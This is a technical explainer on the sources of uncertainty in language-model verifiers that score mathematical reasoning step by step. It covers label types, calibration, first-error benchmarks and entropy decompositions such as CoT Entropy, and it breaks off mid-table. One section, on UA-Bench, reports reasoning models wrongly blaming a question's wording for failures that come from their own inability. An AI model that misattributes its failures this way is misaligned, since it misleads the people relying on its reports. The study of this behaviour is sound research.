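# Separating the sources of uncertainty when a language model checks reasoning step by step

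## What a step-by-step verifier does and what its score means

Large language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their working step by step, and a second model can judge each step. Developers use these judgements to choose among several attempted solutions and to reward a model during training. The model that writes the solution is the reasoner, also called the generator or the policy. The model that judges it is the verifier, also called the judge or, when it scores every step, a process reward model.

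A verifier usually attaches a degree of confidence to its judgement. If it gives a step a 60% chance of being right, the remaining 40% might reflect the reasoning, a standard on which experts would disagree, or the verifier's lack of knowledge, and these call for different responses. They are hard to tell apart, partly because the 60% can be a probability of different things, depending mostly on the labels used to train the verifier.

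### From a solution to a row of scores

Formatting largely determines where one step ends and the next begins. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told their reasoners to write exam-style proofs in steps and discarded solutions that had only a few long, dense blocks. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, split a set of olympiad proofs at paragraph breaks and merged the pieces evenly when a proof had more than thirty pieces. This matters because a step that contains three claims gets one verdict, so doubt about any of the claims becomes doubt about the whole step.

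Write Q for the problem and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the steps. The problem together with the steps written so far is a prefix. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, define the score of step t as

rₜ = P(Eₜ = 0 | Q, s₁, …, sₜ),

where Eₜ is 1 if the step contains an error and 0 if it does not. The verifier sees the prefix up to step t and nothing after it. Many other verifiers read the whole solution at once, final answer included, and return the number of the first bad step, or −1 if they find none.

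Turning scores into a verdict requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and takes the first step that scores below it as the predicted error. If no step does, the solution passes. Some verifiers output numbers on no fixed scale, so a score of 0.4 from one of them can't be read as a pass or a fail until someone picks a cut-off. For these verifiers, the experiments in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) use whichever cut-off does best on one part of the test set.

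To score a whole solution, researchers either multiply the step scores or take the lowest. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, so the same scores can make a solution look shaky or sound. Each score is conditioned on the text of the earlier steps, including any mistakes. The product would equal the probability of an error-free solution if each score were instead conditioned on all those steps being correct.

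### A number, or a critique and then a verdict

The simpler kind of verifier is a trained scorer, which reads the prefix and outputs a number without explaining it. A generative verifier writes text, typically a critique of the step, called a rationale, followed by a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". A general-purpose language model can do this from a prompt alone, which is much of the appeal. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, note that specialised verifiers built on older models soon fall behind newer general-purpose models.

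A generative verifier still produces a numerical score. Ye and colleagues ask the model whether the step contains an error, take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and divide the probability of "no" by the sum of the two. If the model puts 0.06 on "yes" and 0.54 on "no", with the rest on other words, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. This score depends on the particular critique the model sampled. A second critique of the same step may give a different score, sometimes on the other side of 0.5. A trained scorer with fixed weights does not have this source of variation.

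The evidence is mixed on whether the critique improves the verdict. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two verifiers from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One gave bare verdicts and the other wrote a rationale before each verdict. The bare-verdict model was slightly better at locating the first error, scoring 67.5 against 65.7 on the benchmark ProcessBench. But when the team used each verifier to provide rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, the reasoner trained with the rationale-writing verifier did better, averaging 47.4% across six mathematics tests against 44.1% with the other.

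The rationale is not always the reason for the verdict, either. Zhou and colleagues examined failures of Qwen3-8B and found critiques that repeated a wrong calculation instead of redoing it. When they altered the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before each critique began, the verdicts changed. On one part of ProcessBench, at the best setting, a push towards strictness cut missed errors by 33.3% and a push towards leniency cut false alarms by 56.5%. These results come from a single small model, and the team chose the setting after trying many, so the reductions are probably overstated. Still, they are hard to explain if the verdict rests entirely on the critique. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks whether a verifier's explanation and error location agree with those of human experts. Adding that requirement lowered the average score by 9.0 points, because some correct verdicts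 came with a wrong explanation, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 65.1.

In *GPRM* (2026), the verifier's input includes its own earlier verdicts along with the solution, so its score for step six, for example, depends partly on its verdict for step three.

### Two ways to make the labels

A verifier learns from examples of steps with labels attached, and there are two common ways to get the labels. One is to pay people. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, holds about 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to some 12,000 problems. As Ye and colleagues describe it, annotators read solutions that GPT-4 had written to competition problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the marks stop at the first error. (For their own tests Ye and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct, which is a choice somebody has to make.)

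In Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, Wang and colleagues infer the quality of a step from how solutions turn out, so nobody has to read the step. The general method is to stop the solution after step t, have a reasoner finish it several times, and check each final answer against the known one. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the estimate for that prefix is 0.75. The method needs a known final answer, so it cannot label an open-ended proof. The estimate also depends on which reasoner writes the continuations, because a stronger one will reach the correct answer from more bad prefixes.

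A verifier trained on human marks predicts step correctness, which is whether a step is valid given the problem and the steps before it. A verifier trained on counted continuations predicts success probability, which is the chance that a given reasoner, continuing from the prefix, reaches the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues write that process reward models only measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This is a fair description of models that follow Math-Shepherd, but not of those trained on the human marks in PRM800K.

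Step-correctness labels can come from a computer proof checker as well as from people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each proof both in ordinary prose and in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. They then used the check on each formal step to label the matching sentence, which produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs with no human annotation. A formal step can fail because of a translation problem even when the mathematics is correct, so they used a second model to identify these cases, though it does so imperfectly.

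### Dividing by x

Take the problem "find the sum of the real solutions of x² = 5x". A reasoner writes: "Divide by x, so x = 5."

The step is invalid because dividing by x assumes that x is not zero, which loses the solution x = 0. But the question asks for the sum of the solutions, which is 5 with or without the zero. Every continuation therefore reaches the right answer unless it makes a new mistake, whether or not the reasoner notices the lost solution.

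An ideal step-correctness verifier should therefore score this step near 0, while an ideal success-probability verifier should score it near 1, and both scores would be correct. For a second solution that begins "x² − 5x = 0, so x(x − 5) = 0, so x = 0 or x = 5", both scores should be near 1. Counting continuations cannot distinguish the two solutions, because the success score is near 1 for both.

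If the question is instead "how many real solutions are there?", the gap mostly closes. The step is still invalid, but a reasoner that continues from it will now answer one instead of two, unless it catches the error. Whether an invalid step leads to a wrong answer depends on the question and on how likely the reasoner is to catch the error, neither of which affects whether the algebra is valid.

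A sound step can also get a low success score. After a sound first step on a hard problem, a weak reasoner may still have only a one in ten chance of finishing, so the step scores 0.1.

Verifiers seem to learn this difference from their labels. Zhou and colleagues quote a ProcessBench score of 28.9 for a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data, while Rahman and colleagues give 56.5 for a version trained on PRM800K. ProcessBench uses human labels, as does PRM800K, so the second model's training matched the test more closely. But the two training datasets also differ in other ways, such as their problems and label noise, so the 27.6-point gap cannot be attributed entirely to what the labels measure.

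Rahman and colleagues report a related effect. They made training data by having a model verify solutions, and in one condition the model could see the correct final answer. Verifiers trained on that data scored 66.4, slightly below the 67.5 of verifiers trained on a majority vote over sixteen blind checks. They suggest that the model anchors on the answer, so it passes flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and fails sound steps when it is wrong. Dividing by x, for example, would pass in a solution that reached the right answer. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence for it.

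### Three measurements of a score

Entropy measures how undecided a yes/no verdict is. If the verifier gives "correct" a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. It is about 0.08 bits at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, because it doesn't depend on which verdict the score favors. In the example above, the step-correctness score of 0.01 and the success score of 0.99 therefore have the same entropy, although one verifier is confident that the step is wrong and the other that the solution will succeed. A verdict with low entropy can still be wrong.

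A verifier is calibrated if about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other score. "Correct" must refer to a single event, because a verifier that is perfectly calibrated for success probability will be badly calibrated for step correctness on steps like the division by x. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because the valid and the invalid solution get the same score.

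Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the sample that Ye and colleagues took from PRM800K, 129 of 1,152 steps contained an error. A verifier that gave every step a score of 0.888 would be calibrated on that sample but useless, because it would not distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

The area under the ROC curve reveals this. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of positive cases that score above it against the share of negative cases that do. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5, as does the constant 0.888. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so a verifier that scored every valid step at 0.60 and every invalid one at 0.55 would have an area of 1 but be badly calibrated.

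What counts as a positive case matters here too. One can ask whether the score separates valid steps from invalid ones. Ye and colleagues instead ask whether a measure of the verifier's uncertainty separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is more relevant to anyone deciding when to trust the verifier.

### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers test step-by-step verifiers mainly on two benchmarks. ProcessBench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve models, to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Human experts marked the earliest error in each solution or passed it as correct. Hard2Verify, from Pandit and colleagues, is harder. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. They marked a step wrong if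 it rested on an earlier mistake or cited a result without enough support. The ProcessBench experts were more lenient about gaps, and counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution.

Both benchmarks score the search for the first error with a measure called F1, which is not the usual statistic of that name. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error (where the verifier must name the right step) and one on solutions without. The harmonic mean is low when either accuracy is low. With a basic prompt, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode passed 94.0% of the sound Hard2Verify solutions and located the error in 12.8% of the flawed ones, according to Zhou and colleagues. Its F1 was therefore 22.4, compared with an ordinary average of 53.4.

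| Verifier | ProcessBench, first-error F1 | Hard2Verify, first-error F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | – | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | – | same |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | – | same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | – | same |
| Qwen3-14B (thinking mode on Hard2Verify only) | 71.6 | 30.4 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.7 | 17.7 | same |
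| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.6 | 8.4 | same |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | Pandit and colleagues, October 2025 |

The values fall steeply from the first column to the second for all three open models. Pandit and colleagues found the cause in their 2025 tests, where weaker verifiers stopped catching errors and accepted almost every step. A "correct" verdict from such a verifier is almost uninformative, even when its confidence score is high.

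The 2026 Hard2Verify results for the strongest models measure an easier task than finding the first error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored whether the verifier judged the whole solution correctly, averaging its accuracy on sound and on flawed solutions. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0, with Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) pools all the individual steps and reports a balanced F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps, but this figure doesn't account for false alarms. GPT-5 had already scored 89.7 on whole solutions and 85.8 on pooled steps in 2025. Because the prompts differ between papers, these results are poor evidence that progress has stopped, but they show no sign of a large improvement either.

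On ProcessBench, *GPRM* lists o1-mini, a model from 2024, at 87.9, above every 2026 model in the table. Differences in prompts and marking conventions are a likelier explanation than o1-mini being better at mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K does better on ProcessBench than its size would suggest. It scored 83.0, within two points of Claude Sonnet 5, and they note that the benchmark's short solutions come from the same distribution as the verifier's training data. On whole solutions in Hard2Verify, the same verifier scored 63.1, against 83.1 for Sonnet 5.

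## Five places doubt can come from

When a verifier gives a step a score of 0.6, at least five sources of doubt could keep the score away from 0 or 1. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would reduce each one.

The solution may be unfinished. A verifier that predicts success probability has to account for everything the reasoner might still write. If the reasoner succeeds from this prefix six times in ten, even a perfect verifier should output 0.6. Writing out the continuation removes this doubt, because the final answer is then either right or wrong. This doubt shouldn't affect a verifier that predicts step correctness, because later steps can't change whether a step followed from what came before it.

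Doubt can arise because a problem has two readings or because experts hold steps to different standards. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that their Lean-based labels can mark a true but poorly justified step as an error where ProcessBench would accept it. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, are stricter still. Under them, a step is bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even when everything in it is true. Even a verifier with perfect mathematical ability could not determine the right verdict without being told which rule applied. The remedy is to clarify the problem or the standard.

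The verifier may not know enough. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-4o mini answering 6 when asked for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. The digit is 5, and nothing about it is ambiguous or random. A better verifier or more labelled examples would reduce this kind of doubt, and sometimes looking things up is enough. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge model searches the web when its uncertainty is too high, and passes the case to a person if the search doesn't help.

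The verdict may also change from run to run, or with the wording of the prompt. Averaging more runs removes the first kind of variation, and averaging over several prompts reduces the second, but the verifier's typical verdict may still be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran each of their verifiers three times. On Hard2Verify, the standard deviation was 4.5 points for an untrained Qwen3-4B, but between 0.2 and 1.4 points for four commercial models from 2026. Many verdicts can change between runs even when the average score barely does. If a verifier decided one in ten of the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions by coin toss, its accuracy would vary by only about 0.3 points between runs.

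Finally, the verifier may have learned from noisy labels. A label based on a few continuations carries sampling error, and human annotators make mistakes. More continuations or annotators per label would reduce these errors. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels the reasoning steps behind software tests by counting successful continuations, and a manual check changed 46 of 450 labels (10.2%). Some of those corrections probably have nothing to do with sampling, because the counts measure success while the human checkers looked at the reasoning. Extra continuations would not remove that difference.

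Repetition is no help either when the labelling method makes the same mistake every time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 99 proofs from their unfiltered data without showing it the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the disputed failures came from the formal translation, and the team removed the error classes responsible. In each of the two largest classes that remained, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Running Lean again on those steps would give the same labels. (The auditor can be wrong too, so these counts are only a rough guide to the noise.)

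A wrong label is a different problem from an item with no single right label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 fact-checking examples and found 117 mislabelled (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). Better annotation would fix the mislabelled examples, but the ambiguous ones need a clearer claim or rule.

Different sources of doubt can look the same in a verifier's results. On a test of 200 labelled proofs, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Each model disagreed with the labels on roughly 20% to 28% of the proofs, so if their errors were independent, we would expect all four to miss fewer than one proof. Either the models lack the same knowledge or some of the labels are wrong. A better verifier would help if the models lack knowledge, but if the labels are wrong, it would still be marked wrong on those proofs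 until someone corrected them.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much anyone learns about the item, as when experts really disagree. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with an unfamiliar coin. More tosses will show whether the coin is fair, but not how the next toss will land. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies the distinction to a model that stands in for human graders. It treats the spread of the experts' labels as aleatoric and the model's uncertainty about that spread as epistemic.

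Doubt about the unwritten continuation can be aleatoric for whoever builds the verifier but epistemic for whoever builds the reasoner, so aleatoric doubt can't simply be assigned to the reasoning and epistemic doubt to the verifier. Suppose a weak reasoner succeeds from a given prefix 30% of the time. For a verifier that knows this rate exactly, the outcome is pure chance, with an entropy of 0.88 bits, and further training of the verifier won't lower it. But the success rate is low because the reasoner lacks skill. If a stronger reasoner succeeds from the same prefix 95% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits.

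A stronger reasoner doesn't always reduce the doubt. If it raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Changing the reasoner also means we are now asking whether a different model will succeed. Writing out the original model's continuation shows whether that model succeeds.

| Source of doubt | What would shrink it | Aleatoric or epistemic? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten continuation | Writing it out | Aleatoric for a given reasoner, though a stronger reasoner would change the odds |
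| Ambiguous problem or unsettled standard | Clarifying it | Aleatoric until someone clarifies it |
| Verifier's lack of knowledge | A better verifier or more labels | Epistemic |
| Variation between runs and prompts | Averaging more runs and prompts | Neither fits well: it is random, but averaging removes it |
| Noise in the training labels | More continuations or annotators per label | Aleatoric in a single label, epistemic in the verifier that learned from it |

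Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to change. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain variation that a simpler one has to treat as noise, and that the source of an uncertainty and its nature are separate questions. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring more features of an item can reduce its aleatoric uncertainty. Writing out the continuation does this by letting the verifier see the rest of the solution.

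*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much data of the usual kind we collect, even though a single example from elsewhere would remove it. The division by x in the question about the sum of the solutions is one such case, because one human label would expose the invalid step that a million continuations would not.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the two terms have too many meanings to be useful, and proposes starting from the decision that someone has to make. Current usage supports this conclusion. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) classify a wrong answer as an epistemic error if the model's stated confidence was above 0.5, and as an aleatoric error otherwise. An error can therefore change class because the model stated lower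 confidence, even if the question and the model's knowledge stayed the same. For a step verifier, the list of interventions is a safer guide than these two terms.

### The reasoner's own hesitation

A reasoner's indecision about which step to write is easy to confuse with its chance of reaching the right answer. When solving x² − 5x = 0, it may be evenly split between factoring and using the quadratic formula, although both lead to the right answer. If the question asks how many solutions there are, it may also divide by x without hesitation, lose the solution x = 0, and give the wrong number.

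Guo and colleagues trained a language model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. They tested it on factual questions, so the figures may not apply to mathematics. Across six datasets, 38% of the model's wrong answers contained a marker before training and 59% after it, so about two in five wrong answers still had no marker. False alarms were also common before training. In a test where a second signal, read from the model's internal state, helped decide which markers to act on, 53.5% of flagged answers were wrong before training and 83.2% after it. Training can therefore make the markers better predictors of failure, but a developer who wants the probability of success should estimate it directly.

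### Is all doubt in mathematics ignorance?

There is a simple argument that mathematics has no aleatoric uncertainty. The problem and the earlier steps determine whether a step is valid, just as arithmetic determines the digits of the square root of 2. If two experts disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Any doubt a verifier has must therefore come from ignorance. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) takes a similar view of open conjectures, treating the probability of such a statement as a reflection of limited reasoning ability rather than randomness in the mathematics. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this assumption in its experiments. It uses mathematics benchmarks because they have clear-cut answers and treats aleatoric effects as negligible, while granting that some ambiguity may remain.

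The argument covers step correctness only. Whether a reasoner will succeed from a given prefix can be a matter of chance even when every mathematical fact involved is known. (If the reasoner always picks its most likely next word, the prefix fixes the continuation, and the doubt is about a computation that nobody has run yet.)

Even for step correctness, the existing labels cause difficulties. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) asked PRM800K annotators to mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They were to mark ambiguous steps neutral, such as a subtly misleading step or a suggestion that was technically valid but poor.

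Suppose a reasoner squares both sides of x² = 5x to get x⁴ = 25x². The step is valid, but it introduces the false solution x = −5 and brings the answer no closer. A verifier could be certain of all this and still not know how an annotator would mark the step, because algebra doesn't determine whether a step is reasonable. One fair response is to have the verifier judge only validity, which would settle this example. The verifier would then need labels that record only validity, but a negative label in PRM800K can also mean "unreasonable".

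Doubt can come from an ambiguous question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies a few such questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. In one, the word "this" could refer only to watching shows or to two activities together, and the official answer assumes both. A step that counts only the shows is valid on the first reading and invalid on the second. Better arithmetic would not resolve this doubt, but a clarification from the person who set the problem would.

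In the division example, the step's validity depends on how the question is worded. If the question asks for the positive solution of x² = 5x instead of the sum of the solutions, "Divide by x, so x = 5" becomes valid, because x cannot be zero. Markers could still disagree, depending on how strict they are, about whether the reasoner should state that x is not zero. In a word problem where x is the side of a square, x has to be positive even though this isn't written down, and markers could again disagree about whether the step should mention it.

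So the argument holds only when the problem and the marking standard are fully stated. In that case, any doubt about a step's validity comes from the verifier's ignorance. If either is left open, some doubt will remain even for the best verifier.

### Varying the question to find the source

If clarification removes one kind of doubt, it can also be used to measure it. This is the idea behind input clarification ensembling, the method that Hou and colleagues propose. One language model writes several clarified versions of a question, a second model answers each version, and the method compares the answers. Write X for the question, C for the clarification and Y for the answer. Then

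H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)].

The left side is the entropy of the answers pooled over all clarifications. The last term is the average entropy that remains after a clarification is given. The mutual information I(Y; C | X) measures how much learning the clarification would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Hou and colleagues treat the mutual information as the aleatoric part and the remaining entropy as roughly epistemic, assuming that an ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

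Suppose the GSM8K question has two equally likely readings. If the model always answers 10 on one reading and 14 on the other, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information. If the model is evenly split between 10 and 14 on both readings, the total is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero. The pooled answers have the same distribution in both cases, so we can only tell the cases apart by comparing the answers under each clarification.

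Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on whatever researchers vary, so it isn't always aleatoric. In the older method of deep ensembles, researchers vary the model instead of the question, and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. Ye and colleagues vary the verifier's rationales and also call it epistemic.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric term could identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset with human annotations of ambiguity. The area under the ROC curve was 71.7% with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8% with the dataset's own, so most of GPT-4's shortfall came from clarifications that missed the ambiguity. Asking the model directly how confident it was that the question was ambiguous gave 55.0%, and computing the aleatoric term by varying the examples in the prompt gave 53.6%, both close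 to guessing. The scores with the two kinds of clarification rose to 81.3% and 96.7%, respectively, on a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions that the team generated with ChatGPT.

The advantage largely disappears when the aim is only to find wrong answers. On 200 GSM8K problems, this method's total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of 89.7%, against 88.2% for the entropy of repeated answers. The extra work is worthwhile for someone who intends to act on the source of the doubt. For a step verifier, the clarifications could include different marking standards as well as different readings of the problem.

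### Reading the source from several answers

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, left the question unchanged and looked for the source of uncertainty in the answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama3-8B-Instruct or GPT-3.5-turbo and kept the questions where the answers disagreed most. A second model, o1-mini, then read the ten answers, which the prompt attributed to someone called Tom, and judged whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

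The team had no true labels to check these diagnoses against, so they clarified every question and measured how far the uncertainty fell. If the diagnoses are right, the uncertainty should fall most for the questions o1-mini classified as ambiguous.

| Dataset and answering model | Fall when diagnosed "ambiguous" | Fall when diagnosed "both" | Fall when diagnosed "knowledge gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
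| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as predicted in all four rows, which is some evidence that the answers carry information about the source of the uncertainty. But clarifying a question should do little to reduce uncertainty caused by a knowledge gap, and here it removed between a quarter and a half of it. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the difference between "ambiguous" and "knowledge gap" was only 4 points. Either many diagnoses were wrong, or clarifying a question also supplies some of the missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their test cannot rule out the first.

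They also had o1-mini name the missing fact, retrieved a passage about it from the web and asked the question again. On uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. o1-mini's accuracy on the chemistry questions rose only from 52.2% to 56.5%. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of just 23 questions, in which case the gain is one question. Of the 40 cases the team inspected by hand, 23 were still wrong after retrieval, usually because of slips in logic or long calculations. A verifier checking mathematics may likewise have every fact it needs and still fail to carry out the check.

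### Asking the model to name the source

An approach that takes less computation is to ask the model where its doubt comes from. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark of over 3,500 questions. For each question, a model must either answer, declare the question defective ("data uncertain") or declare it beyond its ability ("model uncertain"). The defective questions include mathematics problems with a condition removed. "Model uncertain" counts as the right response to any sound question that the model fails to answer. Each of the two labels gets an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated after an adjustment for the different numbers of questions.

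The team tested 18 model versions, all from 2024 and 2025 and since overtaken. These are some of the results on the reasoning questions:

| Model | Answer accuracy | "Data uncertain" F1 | "Model uncertain" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
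| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Higher accuracy did not make models better at identifying the source of their uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model but was far from the best at this. The two versions of Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate, but the thinking version never correctly reported that a question was beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume that a solution exists, so when it can't find one, it attributes its failure to the question.

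The thinking version of Qwen3-235B gets a "data uncertain" F1 of 68.1, barely above the 66.7 that a model would get by declaring every question defective. A low "model uncertain" score is hard to interpret because two different failures reduce it in the same way. A model may fail to notice its doubt and confidently give a wrong answer, or it may notice the difficulty but wrongly blame the question.

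In the team's examples, models mistake missing information for a limit of their own ability, and also do the reverse. One problem compared two people's output of chocolate but left out the rate needed to work out the total. Models often introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then reported being unable to determine them. Another question was which joke an editor had removed from a Wikipedia page on a particular leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't produce it often labelled the question vague. A verifier that made the same mistakes would request clarification of a step it had failed to follow, or send an ambiguous step to a stronger verifier that could do no better.

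Training helps to some extent. Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them too hard or incomplete, and rewarded a model for a correct answer or a correct diagnosis. With 5,000 training examples, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on "model uncertain" and from 47.4 to 66.2 on "data uncertain", with no loss of accuracy on the reasoning questions. Ordinary training on answerable problems alone lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's average over the two scores from 45.9 to 17.3, while training that included the rewritten problems raised it to 61.0. The benchmark allows only one diagnosis per question, so it leaves out cases where a model lacks the skill to see that a problem is incomplete.

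## Splitting the entropy of a verdict over sampled rationales

Prompting a verifier to name the source of its uncertainty works only if it can identify that source. An alternative is to have it check the same step several times and calculate the source from how the verdicts vary. In February 2025, Ye and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called CoT Entropy, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also split the entropy into two parts, which they call aleatoric and epistemic. The total entropy is a modestly useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. The two parts are much harder to interpret, because both are calculated from text generated by a single model.

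### Averaging the verdict over rationales

CoT Entropy builds on semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced for questions with free-text answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so an entropy calculated from the wording would overstate the model's uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out three steps that avoid this: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Grouping is easy for a verifier because it has only two possible verdicts.

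Averaging over rationales is also an older idea. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the verifier writes several critiques of a solution and the score is the average probability of "yes" across them, so a mistake in one critique counts for less. Ye and colleagues calculate the entropy of a similar average for each step:

1. Give the verifier the problem, the earlier steps and the new step. Ask for a short rationale, followed by "yes" or "no" on whether the step contains an error.
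2. Sample ten responses at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the text varies from run to run.
3. After rationale k, calculate the step's score as before, from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and call it pₖ.
4. Average the ten values to get p̄, and calculate its entropy, H(p̄).

The verdict under test is an eleventh response, sampled at temperature 0.1 so that it stays close to the model's most likely text. If the method works, wrong verdicts will tend to have a higher CoT Entropy than right ones.

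The published formula and recipe differ slightly. The formula averages over all the rationales, as above, while the recipe groups the responses by verdict and adds up the probabilities within each group. Suppose every rationale gives "no" a probability of 0.9, and nine of the ten responses end in "no". The formula gives an average of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. Read literally, the recipe gives the groups totals of 8.1 and 0.1, so "no" gets a share of 0.99 and the entropy is about 0.1 bits. The difference almost vanishes when every pₖ is close to 0 or 1.

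### The two parts of the total

Write E for the verdict and C for the rationale. The total then splits in the way that Hou and colleagues split theirs, with rationales in place of clarifications:

H(p̄) = (1/10) Σₖ H(pₖ) + I(E; C).

The average of the ten entropies measures the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the verifier has written a rationale, which Ye and colleagues call aleatoric. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information between the verdict and the rationale, which they call epistemic. It is never negative, because the entropy of averaged distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies.

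Here are some examples, in bits:

| Values of pₖ after ten rationales | Total | "Aleatoric" part | "Epistemic" part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| All 0.01, although the step is valid | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

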